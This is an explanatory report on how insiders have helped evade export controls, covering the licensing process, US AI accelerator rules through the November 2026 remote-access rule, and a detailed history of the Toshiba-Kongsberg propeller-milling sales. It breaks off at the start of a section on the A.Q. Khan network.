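# Insiders who help evade export controls, from Toshiba-Kongsberg to AI chip smuggling

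## How export licensing works and what it takes on trust

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign buyers. Most of them concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a milling machine can cut propellers for ferries or for submarines. Governments usually require a license to export such goods rather than banning their sale. An export license is permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer and destination, and the government decides whether to grant it largely from what the seller writes about the goods, the buyer and the purpose.

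People inside the trade have exploited that dependence for decades. Between 1981 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that Western rules barred it from getting. The sales came to light in 1987. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan bought, and later resold, uranium enrichment equipment through a network of engineers and firms. In 2025 and 2026, US prosecutors charged a series of people with smuggling AI accelerators to China. These chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, are built to train and run AI models. All of these cases involve diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted.

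### The three regimes

During the Cold War, Western states and Japan restricted sales to the Communist bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which operated from Paris until 1994. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agreed on lists of controlled goods and had to approve exceptions unanimously, but each government licensed and policed its own companies. If a seller convinced its own government that a machine fell below the list's technical limits, the other members did not review the sale.

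A separate body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its member states agree on common rules for nuclear-related exports and apply them through national law. Its early guidelines covered equipment made for nuclear use. The group added common rules for dual-use equipment only in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had seen how much of a weapons program a state could buy as ordinary industrial equipment.

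American dual-use controls now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports under the Act and enforces the rules. As BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out, the Act covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. American law therefore still applies to a server in Malaysia when its first owner resells it.

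### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American company sells a server with eight H200 chips to a data center operator in Malaysia. The company first classifies the server by comparing its specifications with the entries on the American control list. For AI accelerators, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a data center chip under the strictest entry. The exporter supplies these figures and normally classifies the product itself, although it can ask BIS for a ruling. Anyone with a test bench can check the figures for a chip that thousands of customers own, but hardly anyone outside the maker can check them for a machine tool built to order. Toshiba Machine took advantage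 of this when it described its milling machines as simpler models.

A West German case shows how easily an exporter may get past licensing controls with a false figure. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws* describes the case in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, an archive that the Institute for Science and International Security compiled in 2003. H+H Metalform made flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes. In August 1985 the German licensing office refused to let it sell one to Standopress, a Russian company. H+H had said the machine was for making brake and hydraulic cylinders, but the suspected purpose was rocket engine casings or centrifuge rotors. H+H appealed and lost. It then withdrew the application on the pretext that the customer had changed the order, and about a week later applied to sell an equally capable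 machine with a lower power rating on the form. The office issued a license and took a year to notice that the sale hadn't needed one at that rating.

The exporter alone then decides whether the sale needs a license, which depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. This is arguably the weakest step, because a company that decides it needs no license does not apply for one, and no licensing official then reads anything about the sale before the goods leave. H+H exploited this step too. German law at the time did not define a machine "specially designed" for making weapons, so the firm argued that any theoretical civilian use made its machines dual-use, a category that Germany then controlled only weakly. In the Malaysian sale, the critical fact would be who owns the buyer, and the buyer supplies that information. Company registers offer some independent evidence, but a nominee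 shareholder can hide the real owner.

The buyer also signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the goods, where and for what. The end user may not be the company that pays for them. All the facts in the statement come from the buyer's side. The exporter's sales staff may be the only outsiders who have met anyone on that side, while the licensing office has only the document. West German officials in the 1980s often took such declarations at face value, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks.

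Before the server ships, the file goes to the exporter's compliance team, which checks that sales obey export law and can hold a shipment. The team compares names with government blacklists, looks for warning signs such as a delivery address that belongs to a freight company, and asks the sales staff about anything odd. This review is more independent when the team has its own sources. If all its information about a customer comes from the account manager, a dishonest account manager can control what the team learns.

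If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The government can also use facts the exporter didn't supply, from intelligence, earlier applications or a visit to the buyer before the decision. Whether it does so depends partly on how many staff it has. Michael Rietz, a German lawyer cited in the H+H account, put the German licensing office at about 85 employees for 100,000 applications in 1988, or nearly 1,200 each. A few years later, after a run of scandals, four times as many employees handled 25,000 applications a year, or about 75 each. Pressure from superiors can have the same effect as a staff shortage. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people allege that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales.

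At the border, the exporter or its freight forwarder files an electronic declaration. BIS estimates that each submission takes three minutes, compared with about half an hour for a license application. Customs officers can check the goods without the exporter's help by opening a crate and comparing its contents with the declaration. But they open few crates, and the contents of a correctly labeled crate don't indicate who will eventually use the server. Goods shipped from an Asian factory to an Asian buyer never pass through American customs.

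Finally, BIS may carry out a post-shipment verification, a government visit to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the documents. This is the strongest check in the ordinary sequence because officials can read the serial numbers off the machines. But they need the host government's cooperation, cannot visit every site, and see only what is there on the day they visit. A dummy server, a non-working replica shown in place of the real machine, may fool a hurried official. Location checks built into the chips would at least work between visits.

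### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them trusted access to the sale, its documents, its inspection or its licensing. The most obvious insiders are the exporter's own employees and managers, who write the technical description and decide what the compliance team sees. Agents and contractors, such as trading houses, brokers, freight forwarders and consultants, handle documents or goods on the exporter's behalf. Technical suppliers, the engineers and firms that make the parts or know how to make them, can often tell from a drawing what a part is for, even if the order form states a different use. Government officials grant licenses, clear cargo and carry out inspections, and they can also choose not to check.

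The same person can move between these roles, as Guenter Welzien did. He retired from the German licensing office in 1985 and became a consultant to exporters, including H+H. After hiring him, H+H won noticeably more favorable rulings on its dual-use exports. His private telephone number was written on the letter refusing the Standopress sale, and H+H apparently consulted him before it appealed. Later, when an obstinate official was holding up another export, Welzien advised the firm to use the official's long absence at a spa to take the matter to his substitute, who did not believe that export officials should prevent exports. That advice required no forged documents, and the office's own checks could hardly detect that Welzien was selling his knowledge of the office.

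An outside buyer who deceives an honest seller is a different problem. Iraq deceived sellers this way to equip its program to enrich uranium with electromagnets. In 1981 Iraqi officials realized that the main equipment for this old method was missing from the nuclear control lists. Over the following decade they bought machine tools, presses, furnaces and electrical gear abroad without telling suppliers the purpose, and Western intelligence agencies learned the program's extent only after UN inspections began in April 1991. Other buyers hide behind a front company, which poses as the real buyer, or use transshipment, which moves goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The seller's engineers and compliance team are a real defense against such buyers, since they have no reason to ignore an order that makes no technical sense.

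That defense disappears when the seller helps write the cover story. In 1986 H+H agreed to supply a flow-forming machine to Taiwan's Chungshan Institute of Science and Technology. Dietrich Hinze, one of the firm's owners, said the true purpose was to make short-range rocket bodies. When a Taiwanese official asked whether H+H objected to a public tender, its representatives said no, but added that publicity would cause trouble with the export license. Following H+H's advice on what to write, the institute then agreed to order a machine ostensibly for gas bottles and various cylinders, and to order the special steel blanks and the matching tool separately. A licensing official who saw only the first contract would have taken it for an ordinary industrial sale.

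US law distinguishes a deceived exporter from a complicit one partly by whether the exporter had "knowledge" of a violation. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues, define knowledge to include both certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. An exporter who has such knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur may not go ahead with the sale, finance it or service the goods.

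Under this definition, deliberate ignorance is no defense, but exporters can still take a good deal on trust. BIS's general guidance is that they have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires it. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a sales manager who knows that the Malaysian buyer is a front can make the company liable even if the compliance team knows nothing. BIS can also impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, whereas a criminal conviction requires willfulness.

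### The AI chip rules since 2022

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI accelerators on October 7, 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test. Since November 17, 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a license wherever it is located, as BIS restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). This change matters more for the smuggling cases. It also applies to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

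GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says BIS issued these rules as interim final rules, which took effect before the public had finished commenting, partly so that buyers could not stockpile. BIS issued another in December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which included controls on the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

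In January 2025 BIS added *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out how chip factories and packaging firms should vet the designers they work for. That month BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The administration also began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and agreed to grant them a few months later.

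Because the AI Diffusion Rule failed, exporters could generally ship advanced chips to an independent company in Singapore or Malaysia without a license until November 2026, unless they knew of a forbidden user or use. The main barrier was the exporter's own belief about the buyer, and no licensing official had to agree with it.

### What may be sold to China

As of December 2026, a company may sell chips of the H200's class or below to China with a license. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, does not, and applications to export it still face a presumption of denial. Chips that fall below the control entries need no license under these controls, though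 rules on military users still apply. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for shipments from a third country and sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists changes in the November 2026 rule and includes none to this policy.

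To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that American customers will suffer no delay and that the computing power shipped to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. It must also confirm that the chips are not for a military user, and send BIS the Chinese buyer's procedures for screening customers and a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Much of this information comes from the buyer and reaches BIS through the exporter. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts of it routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, so it is hard to tell how thorough the checks will be.

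The test of the chips themselves is much better protected. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory with American headquarters and no stake in the deal must test a sample it picks itself and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application describes. The exporter names the laboratory and forwards its certificate, but BIS has the laboratory's address and can ask it directly. A test like this would probably have caught H+H's false power rating, but it can't show who uses the chips after they arrive, which is usually the fact in dispute in the AI chip cases.

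Legal permission has not led to steady trade. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), license applications for Nvidia and AMD chips covered 3.4 million units for China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals included sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The export rules define "military end user" separately, so that listing does not by itself make a company one.

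Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after Kress's statement, but the dispute over AI chips remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

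### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule addresses ways of giving China access to advanced chips without shipping them there. BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

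Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries. An official would therefore review the imaginary Malaysian sale, though probably not if it had taken place in October. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption spares American cloud companies many applications, but it also returns the decisive judgment to the exporter, who determines that the user is American and reports the shipment afterwards.

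The other main part concerns computing power that a Chinese company rents without owning the chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies training their models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. An exporter now needs a license for any data center in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million units of TPP, equal to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

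Morrison Foerster points out that if a data center starts with permitted customers and later passes the threshold with Chinese ones, the license requirement applies to that change of use, even if whoever then holds the chips took no part in the original sale. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face possible restrictions on future exports. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership. But rented computing power never passes through customs, and the data center's own staff keep the customer records and know how much capacity each customer uses.

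## Describing a machine as less capable than it is: Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In 1981, four years before H+H understated the power of its flow-forming machine, two much larger companies used the same method to sell the Soviet Union machines for cutting ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba Corporation, built the machines. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms and electronics manufacturer, built the numerical controllers, the computers that steered them. Each company told its own government that it was exporting simple equipment for a civilian plant in Leningrad. The equipment went to a shipyard there, and American officials later blamed it for making Soviet submarines much harder to hear.

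### The order and the deliveries

Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade body with links to the KGB, made the first approach. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates it to autumn 1979, while *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts it in early 1980. Tekmashimport went to Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine. The Soviet buyers wanted the MBP-110 from Toshiba Machine's catalog. It stood two stories high, weighed 100 to 120 metric tons and could shape propellers up to 11 meters across.

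Wako Koeki then gave up its place in the sale because Japanese export officials were already watching it over its trade with Vietnam. C. Itoh, the large trading house that normally handled Toshiba Machine's exports, took over. Toshiba Machine later admitted using C. Itoh to avoid making the licensing officials suspicious, according to Wrubel.

The buyers also insisted on Kongsberg controllers, although Toshiba Machine had its own. Wicken could not establish why, but Kongsberg had recently won a large order for a plant in Volgodonsk, and Soviet customers had asked for its controllers by name before. The buyers made it clear to both companies that they wanted equipment too advanced to export legally to Eastern Europe, so neither company could claim afterwards that a buyer had fooled it.

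The parties divided the deal into five contracts, which Wrubel lists. In the first, C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines of unspecified type, with spare parts and service for five years. Kongsberg agreed with Tekmashimport to supply a controller and service, and agreed separately with Toshiba Machine to supply the controllers for the MBP-110s. In the last two contracts, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price of the four machines as $17.4 million. Kongsberg's share was worth about $2 million.

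The parties signed the contract on April 24, 1981, in C. Itoh's Moscow office. They initialed 120 pages that specified ordinary two-axis machine tools, according to "Betrayal", an article in *Soviet Trade*, a Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder of press clippings from December 1987. The Soviet buyers and Toshiba Machine had already signed a secret protocol that guaranteed the better machines. The buyers needed such a guarantee because a contract for two-axis tools gave them no claim to anything more. An accurate written record of the sale therefore existed from the beginning, but only the conspirators had copies.

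Toshiba Machine took almost two years to build the machines and fit the controllers. In the spring of 1983 the first one left Yokohama on a Soviet cargo ship, packed in several dozen crates. Customs officers had cleared the crates without opening them. Wicken dates the deliveries to 1983 and the first half of 1984. According to King's College London, two of the four machines were in place at the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad by December 1983 and the other two followed.

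Toshiba Machine later sold the same customer four smaller five-axis milling machines (five, according to "Betrayal") for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg's involvement. These were running in Leningrad by the end of 1984. In June of that year the company also exported 12 cutter heads for the nine-axis machines and software to improve the machines' performance. The deception was thus a continuing practice at Toshiba Machine, and the people who ran it had good reason to think it worked.

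### Why the number of axes mattered

An axis is one direction in which a machine tool can move, along a straight line or by turning. A machine that coordinates two axes at once can cut a curve on a flat surface, such as the outline of a plate. To follow a surface that bends in every direction, the cutter has to travel in three directions and tilt in two more at once, which takes five axes. The MBP-110 coordinated nine, so its computer could direct several cutting heads while holding the propeller at almost any angle.

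Under CoCom's rule, a controller for the Soviet bloc could coordinate no more than two axes at once, and its functions had to be wired in rather than run as a program on a computer. Wicken reconstructs the rule from American regulations of 1985, which largely matched CoCom's. A national government could allow a third axis if the exporter applied for it. Because the rule limited simultaneous movement, a machine's legality depended on its control electronics, not its size.

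That made the rule easy to evade. The controller in the deal, the NC2000, was a reduced version of Kongsberg's main product, the CNC2000. Kongsberg had adapted it for Eastern Europe because it could not sell the original there. According to "Betrayal", a technician could convert a two-axis NC2000 to nine axes with a few virtually undetectable changes to the wiring and circuits, without changing the name on the cabinet.

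The Soviet Navy cared about precise cutting because it makes propellers quieter. Wrubel describes two distinctive sounds that a propeller makes, one of which comes from cavitation. A turning blade lowers the water pressure on one side, and if the pressure falls far enough, the water turns to vapor, forming bubbles that collapse noisily. A ridge left in the metal disturbs the flow and can start cavitation at a lower speed, so a smoothly cut blade lets a submarine go faster before it becomes loud.

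The other sound is a regular beat, known as blade tonals, that arises when the blades pass through the disturbed water behind the hull and its fins. Designers reduce it by using strongly swept and twisted blades, which work better in that water and let the propeller turn more slowly. These blades are hard to make, because a simple machine cuts them in steps and workers then have to grind away the ridges and measure the result by hand. A machine with five or more coordinated axes leaves much less handwork and can repeat the same shape on the next blade.

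### What the companies declared

Both companies lied about what the equipment could do and what it was for. The table compares what they declared with the actual goods, using accounts from Wicken, Wrubel, King's College London and The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*.

| Sale | Declared | Shipped to Leningrad | Who was behind the declaration |
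|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine's first sale (application of May 19, 1981) | Model TDP 70/110, a two-axis "vertical boring and drilling machine" for an electric power utility | Four MBP-110 propeller-milling machines with nine axes, for the Baltic Shipyard | Toshiba Machine's staff, with approval from its top management |
| Kongsberg's controllers (application of 1982) | Two-axis NC2000 units for less advanced machinery at a civilian plant, labeled "spare parts" | NC2000 units that coordinated nine axes, with programming units and propeller software | Bernard John Green, head of sales to state-trading countries, signed it |
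| Toshiba Machine's second sale (1983–84) | "Drilling machines" | Four propeller-milling machines with five axes | Toshiba Machine's top management |

The falsehoods supported one another. A power utility might well need a two-axis boring machine but would have no obvious use for a nine-axis propeller mill, so a true entry in any one box would have made the others look odd. The weakest detail was the model name, TDP 70/110, which Wrubel notes did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures. The Japanese ministry that licensed the sale did not notice that it was missing.

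The machines may also have matched the paperwork for part of the journey. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg downgraded the four large machines before shipment, and that Kongsberg employees converted them back in Leningrad. If so, a customs officer who opened the crates at Yokohama and tested a controller might have found only two coordinated axes. Wicken says only that Kongsberg delivered the nine-axis version. Either way, inspectors at the port would have had to ask why a two-axis tool was so large. A visit to the shipyard would have settled the matter at once, but no Western government could have arranged one.

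### Who knew at Toshiba Machine

Toshiba Corporation hired the New York law firm Mudge Rose Guthrie Alexander & Ferdon, together with a Japanese firm, to investigate its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine. It released their findings on September 9, 1987. TIME's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* describes a 45-page report about secretive meetings, burned records and employees whose objections the company had stifled. Donald Zoeller, who led the inquiry, said that Toshiba Machine had made the sales knowingly and that people "at the highest level" of the company had authorized them.

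According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a news story on the report's release, a small group of top officials decided on the first sale and arranged for the false filings. Internal checks normally let an employee who finds a false figure on a license application take it to a superior, but at Toshiba Machine the superiors had chosen the figure. Some staff who went along with the scheme told investigators they believed other countries were breaking CoCom's rules too.

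The lawyers also found that, of the two trading companies, Wako Koeki was fully aware of the deception and C. Itoh apparently was not. C. Itoh's ignorance is plausible even though the signing took place in its own office. If it saw the contract but not the protocol, it would have read only about two-axis machines.

Many more people than those who made the decision must have known what the machines really were. Soviet engineers came to Japan four times to check the machines' performance, and over 18 months engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install them. A technician aligning a nine-axis mill in a shipyard could hardly have mistaken it for a boring machine in a power plant. Toshiba claimed that few of its employees knew of the sales, but investigators disagreed, according to King's College London. Some technicians, though, may have known what the machine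 was without ever seeing the license application.

Toshiba Machine kept lying after the sales. In 1986, after the former Wako Koeki employee Hitori Kumagai disclosed the deal, the Japanese ministry questioned the company. Employees destroyed documents and gave false answers, apparently with the president's approval. When the ministry asked again in 1987, the company sent more false statements, this time stamped with the president's seal.

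The report is convincing about Toshiba Machine itself, because it damaged the client's own subsidiary and because the subsidiary's officials admitted in court that they had disguised five- and nine-axis machines as two-axis ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. It deserves more caution where it clears the parent company. Toshiba Corporation was paying for the inquiry while the US Congress considered banning its products, and its main defense was that nobody at the parent had known. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account in the agency's journal, reports that in August 1987 the CIA told US officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied any wrongdoing by the company.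 Even if the CIA was right, this would not show that the parent knew about the milling machines.

### Kongsberg and the other toolmakers

The Norwegian police found irregular sales from long before the Toshiba deal. In an October 1987 report, which Wicken analyzes, they examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that 112 had been sold in violation of CoCom's rules.

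That total overstates the deliberate fraud. It equals the number of all the controllers except 29 that coordinated only two axes, so it seems to include 32 early units that Kongsberg sold before 1976, when CoCom's members had not yet agreed whether the rules covered computerized controllers. The police said that nobody could blame the company for those. Another 55 controlled three axes, and Western governments usually granted licenses for such controllers on request. Seven more controlled four axes, but witnesses said they ran machines that could use only three.

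Wicken counts 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union something CoCom would not have accepted. Three were CNC2000s for Volgodonsk, and they came with a "repair shop" that may have let Soviet engineers upgrade simpler units. Ten were five-axis NC2000s for milling machines made by the French company Forest Line. The last four were the nine-axis units for Toshiba Machine. He has no doubt that Kongsberg's Data Division knowingly misled the Norwegian trade ministry in all three cases.

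The three-axis sales are less serious but show how Kongsberg could avoid a check without inventing anything. In August 1977 the company gave the ministry a list of its export products, which said the NC2000 was new and not under embargo. In later applications it referred to that list and left out how many axes each unit could coordinate. Some employees told the police they thought the ministry had given general permission for three axes, and others that CoCom allowed three axes. The police found no such permission. By the time Green applied to export the controllers for Toshiba Machine, officials had been seeing the name NC2000 for about five years, and Wicken thinks they probably treated the order as routine.

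Green had also led Kongsberg's negotiating team. Norwegian prosecutors charged him in April 1987 with giving the authorities false information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) record that he was the only one of eight people under investigation charged by June, when a two-year time limit ran out. Two more people faced charges by October.

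These numbers do not reliably show how many people knew. Norwegian law punished only the false statement to the ministry, not the breach of CoCom's rules itself, and Green had signed the statement. The Data Division was breaking up at the time. Its old head had left, and according to the police, his successor did not know of the falsification. Wicken concludes that Green's sales office and the technicians who worked in Leningrad must have known, and that the division's management may well have known about the clearest violations. King's College London says that Kongsberg's ties to the state made investigators reluctant to look further. That is hard to reconcile with a police report on 13 years of sales, although the police did not establish what the company's top managers knew.

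Money was the most obvious motive. The Data Division had hardly ever made a profit, and in the early 1980s the company was threatening to close it. A state prosecutor, Tor-Aksel Busch, said the division had taken the illegal order to save itself, and Green said Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had obeyed the rules. Before the case, Norway's security police had warned that Soviet buyers looked for companies in financial trouble.

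Wicken more speculatively suggests two further influences. Kongsberg's regular salesmen spent over 100 days a year in Eastern Europe, and their customers were engineers like themselves, so refusing a request may have felt like letting down a colleague. Many Norwegian engineers also saw CoCom as a tool the United States used to protect its own exporters. Green told the press that the system was in a way obsolete and could have only minimal military value.

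Kongsberg supplied controllers for French machines before it supplied them for Toshiba Machine's. Between 1974 and 1976 it provided five-axis controllers for milling machines from Ratier Forest, which later became Forest Line. The customers included the Baltic Shipyard, and most of the machines were for cutting ship propellers, propeller models and turbine blades. France never submitted these sales to CoCom because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the complete package.

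Kongsberg also supplied controllers to machine makers in Sweden, Italy and West Germany for sale in Eastern Europe. The Norwegian police found that since 1976 more than a hundred of its systems had reached the Soviet Union, China or Eastern Europe through manufacturers in other Western countries, in breach of the rules. It is unclear how many of those manufacturers knew that a controller exceeded the limit, but Toshiba Machine did know.

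### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, called the sale a serious loss for the West. American politicians said it had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of what it had been, and Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the range at which NATO could hear them had shrunk from 200 miles to 10. A Pentagon official quoted by Wrubel estimated that the sale had gained the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that catching up would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. According to King's College London, other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it suggests nobody had a sound way to calculate it.

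The Pentagon's case rests mainly on timing. A government source told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in." "Betrayal", the clipping in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, says that by 1986 the US Navy had reported new and far quieter propeller sounds from a few submarines. It adds that five Victor III submarines were harder to track off the American coast in April 1987 than during earlier exercises.

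Wicken reports that American submarines followed a noisy Soviet submarine into harbor, and that it was considerably quieter when it went back to sea some time later. This observation is more telling because it compares a boat with itself, which rules out a new hull design as the cause. But a shipyard that replaces a propeller can also replace pumps or put machinery on softer mountings, and British sources said that the Soviet Navy was trying to fit its older boats with improvements developed for new ones.

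The dates of the new submarine classes fit the Pentagon's account less well. In 1985 Norway's defense chief said the Typhoon, Oscar, Sierra and Akula classes were quieter than older boats. The first Oscar appeared in 1981 and the first Typhoon in 1983, but only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983, so the machines cannot be the reason those first boats were quiet. They could have cut propellers for the Sierra and Akula, which followed in 1984 and 1985, but Soviet designers must have settled the hulls and machinery of both classes well before the machines arrived.

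US officials also changed their minds about which machines cut the submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, they came to believe that the five-axis machines did and that the nine-axis machines served the aircraft carrier program. The five-axis machines did not arrive until late 1984, which leaves even less time for them to have produced the change.

Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Sources at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment said many small changes had halved the noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years and require no single breakthrough, assuming both figures measure the same thing.

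The propeller is also only one of three sources of noise. The others are the machinery, including a nuclear reactor's pumps, and the water moving past the hull. Wicken believes the machinery was the loudest. Norway's defense chief had said that passive sonar, which only listens, could no longer find the quietest diesel submarines. Builders can insulate diesel machinery well, so if these boats were almost inaudible, their propellers and hulls cannot have been very loud. This argument works best at low speeds, because cavitation begins only above a certain speed, so a better propeller would have helped most when a submarine was moving fast.

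Moscow also learned from John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer whose spy ring passed it naval secrets for 17 years. Navy Secretary John Lehman held the ring responsible "in no small measure" for the quieter submarines. In Wrubel's account, the Soviets learned from Walker how well the Americans could hear their propellers, and then looked for Western machine tools. If that is right, Walker's information led the Soviet Navy to want better propellers, which the machine tools then helped it make. The two explanations for the quieter submarines are compatible, although officials in Washington tended to promote one or the other.

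Toshiba's report offered the French machines as a third explanation. Toshiba Machine employees said that while working at the Baltic Shipyard they had seen a Forest Line machine milling a "very twisted propeller" suitable for a quiet submarine. The managing director of Forest Line's parent company told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no such sales, and that any irregular ones must have dated from the 1970s. Toshiba had an interest in blaming someone else, but Kongsberg's records make the sighting credible. The director's answer also does not cover the order in those records, from the early 1980s, for ten more five-axis controllers for French machines.

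American officials replied that the French equipment was probably not good enough. They may have been right, since five-axis machines can differ greatly in accuracy, but no published measurements compare the two makes. The reply was also awkward, because the American government had come to blame Toshiba Machine's own five-axis models.

*The Toshiba Case* says that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine detection. The US Navy had stepped up its research into new detection methods from 1983, when the first machines had only just reached Leningrad, and had spent or budgeted $15 billion on it by 1987. The Navy would anyway have spent at least part of the money later blamed on the sale.

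The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that the machines helped the Soviet Union make quiet propellers faster. Norwegian and American experts largely agreed that Soviet designers already knew how to design a quiet propeller and that Soviet workers could finish one by hand, as American workers still often did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet Navy had about 300 submarines. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, thought most of the Soviet advances were homegrown but named production technology as one of two fields in which outside help had mattered.

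"Betrayal" puts each Toshiba machine's output at 12 to 17 high-quality propellers a year. At that rate, four machines making nothing else could have cut one for every submarine in the fleet in roughly four and a half to six years. That would have been a military gain, because the Soviet Navy could have quieted its existing boats sooner than handwork allowed. The number of submarine propellers the yard cut on these machines has never become public.

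## Expert suppliers and protected officials in the A.Q. Khan network

Toshiba Machine had to lie about its nine-axis propeller mill because it was a single machine with one obvious use. A.Q. Khan's suppliers often had less need to lie. They sold uranium enrichment plants as tubes, flanges, valves and pumps, many of which needed no license. Buying a plant this way takes people who know which parts to order, which suppliers can make them and what the control lists do and don't cover. Khan knew much of this from his work in the Netherlands, and he recruited others who had learned it in the European and South African nuclear industries.

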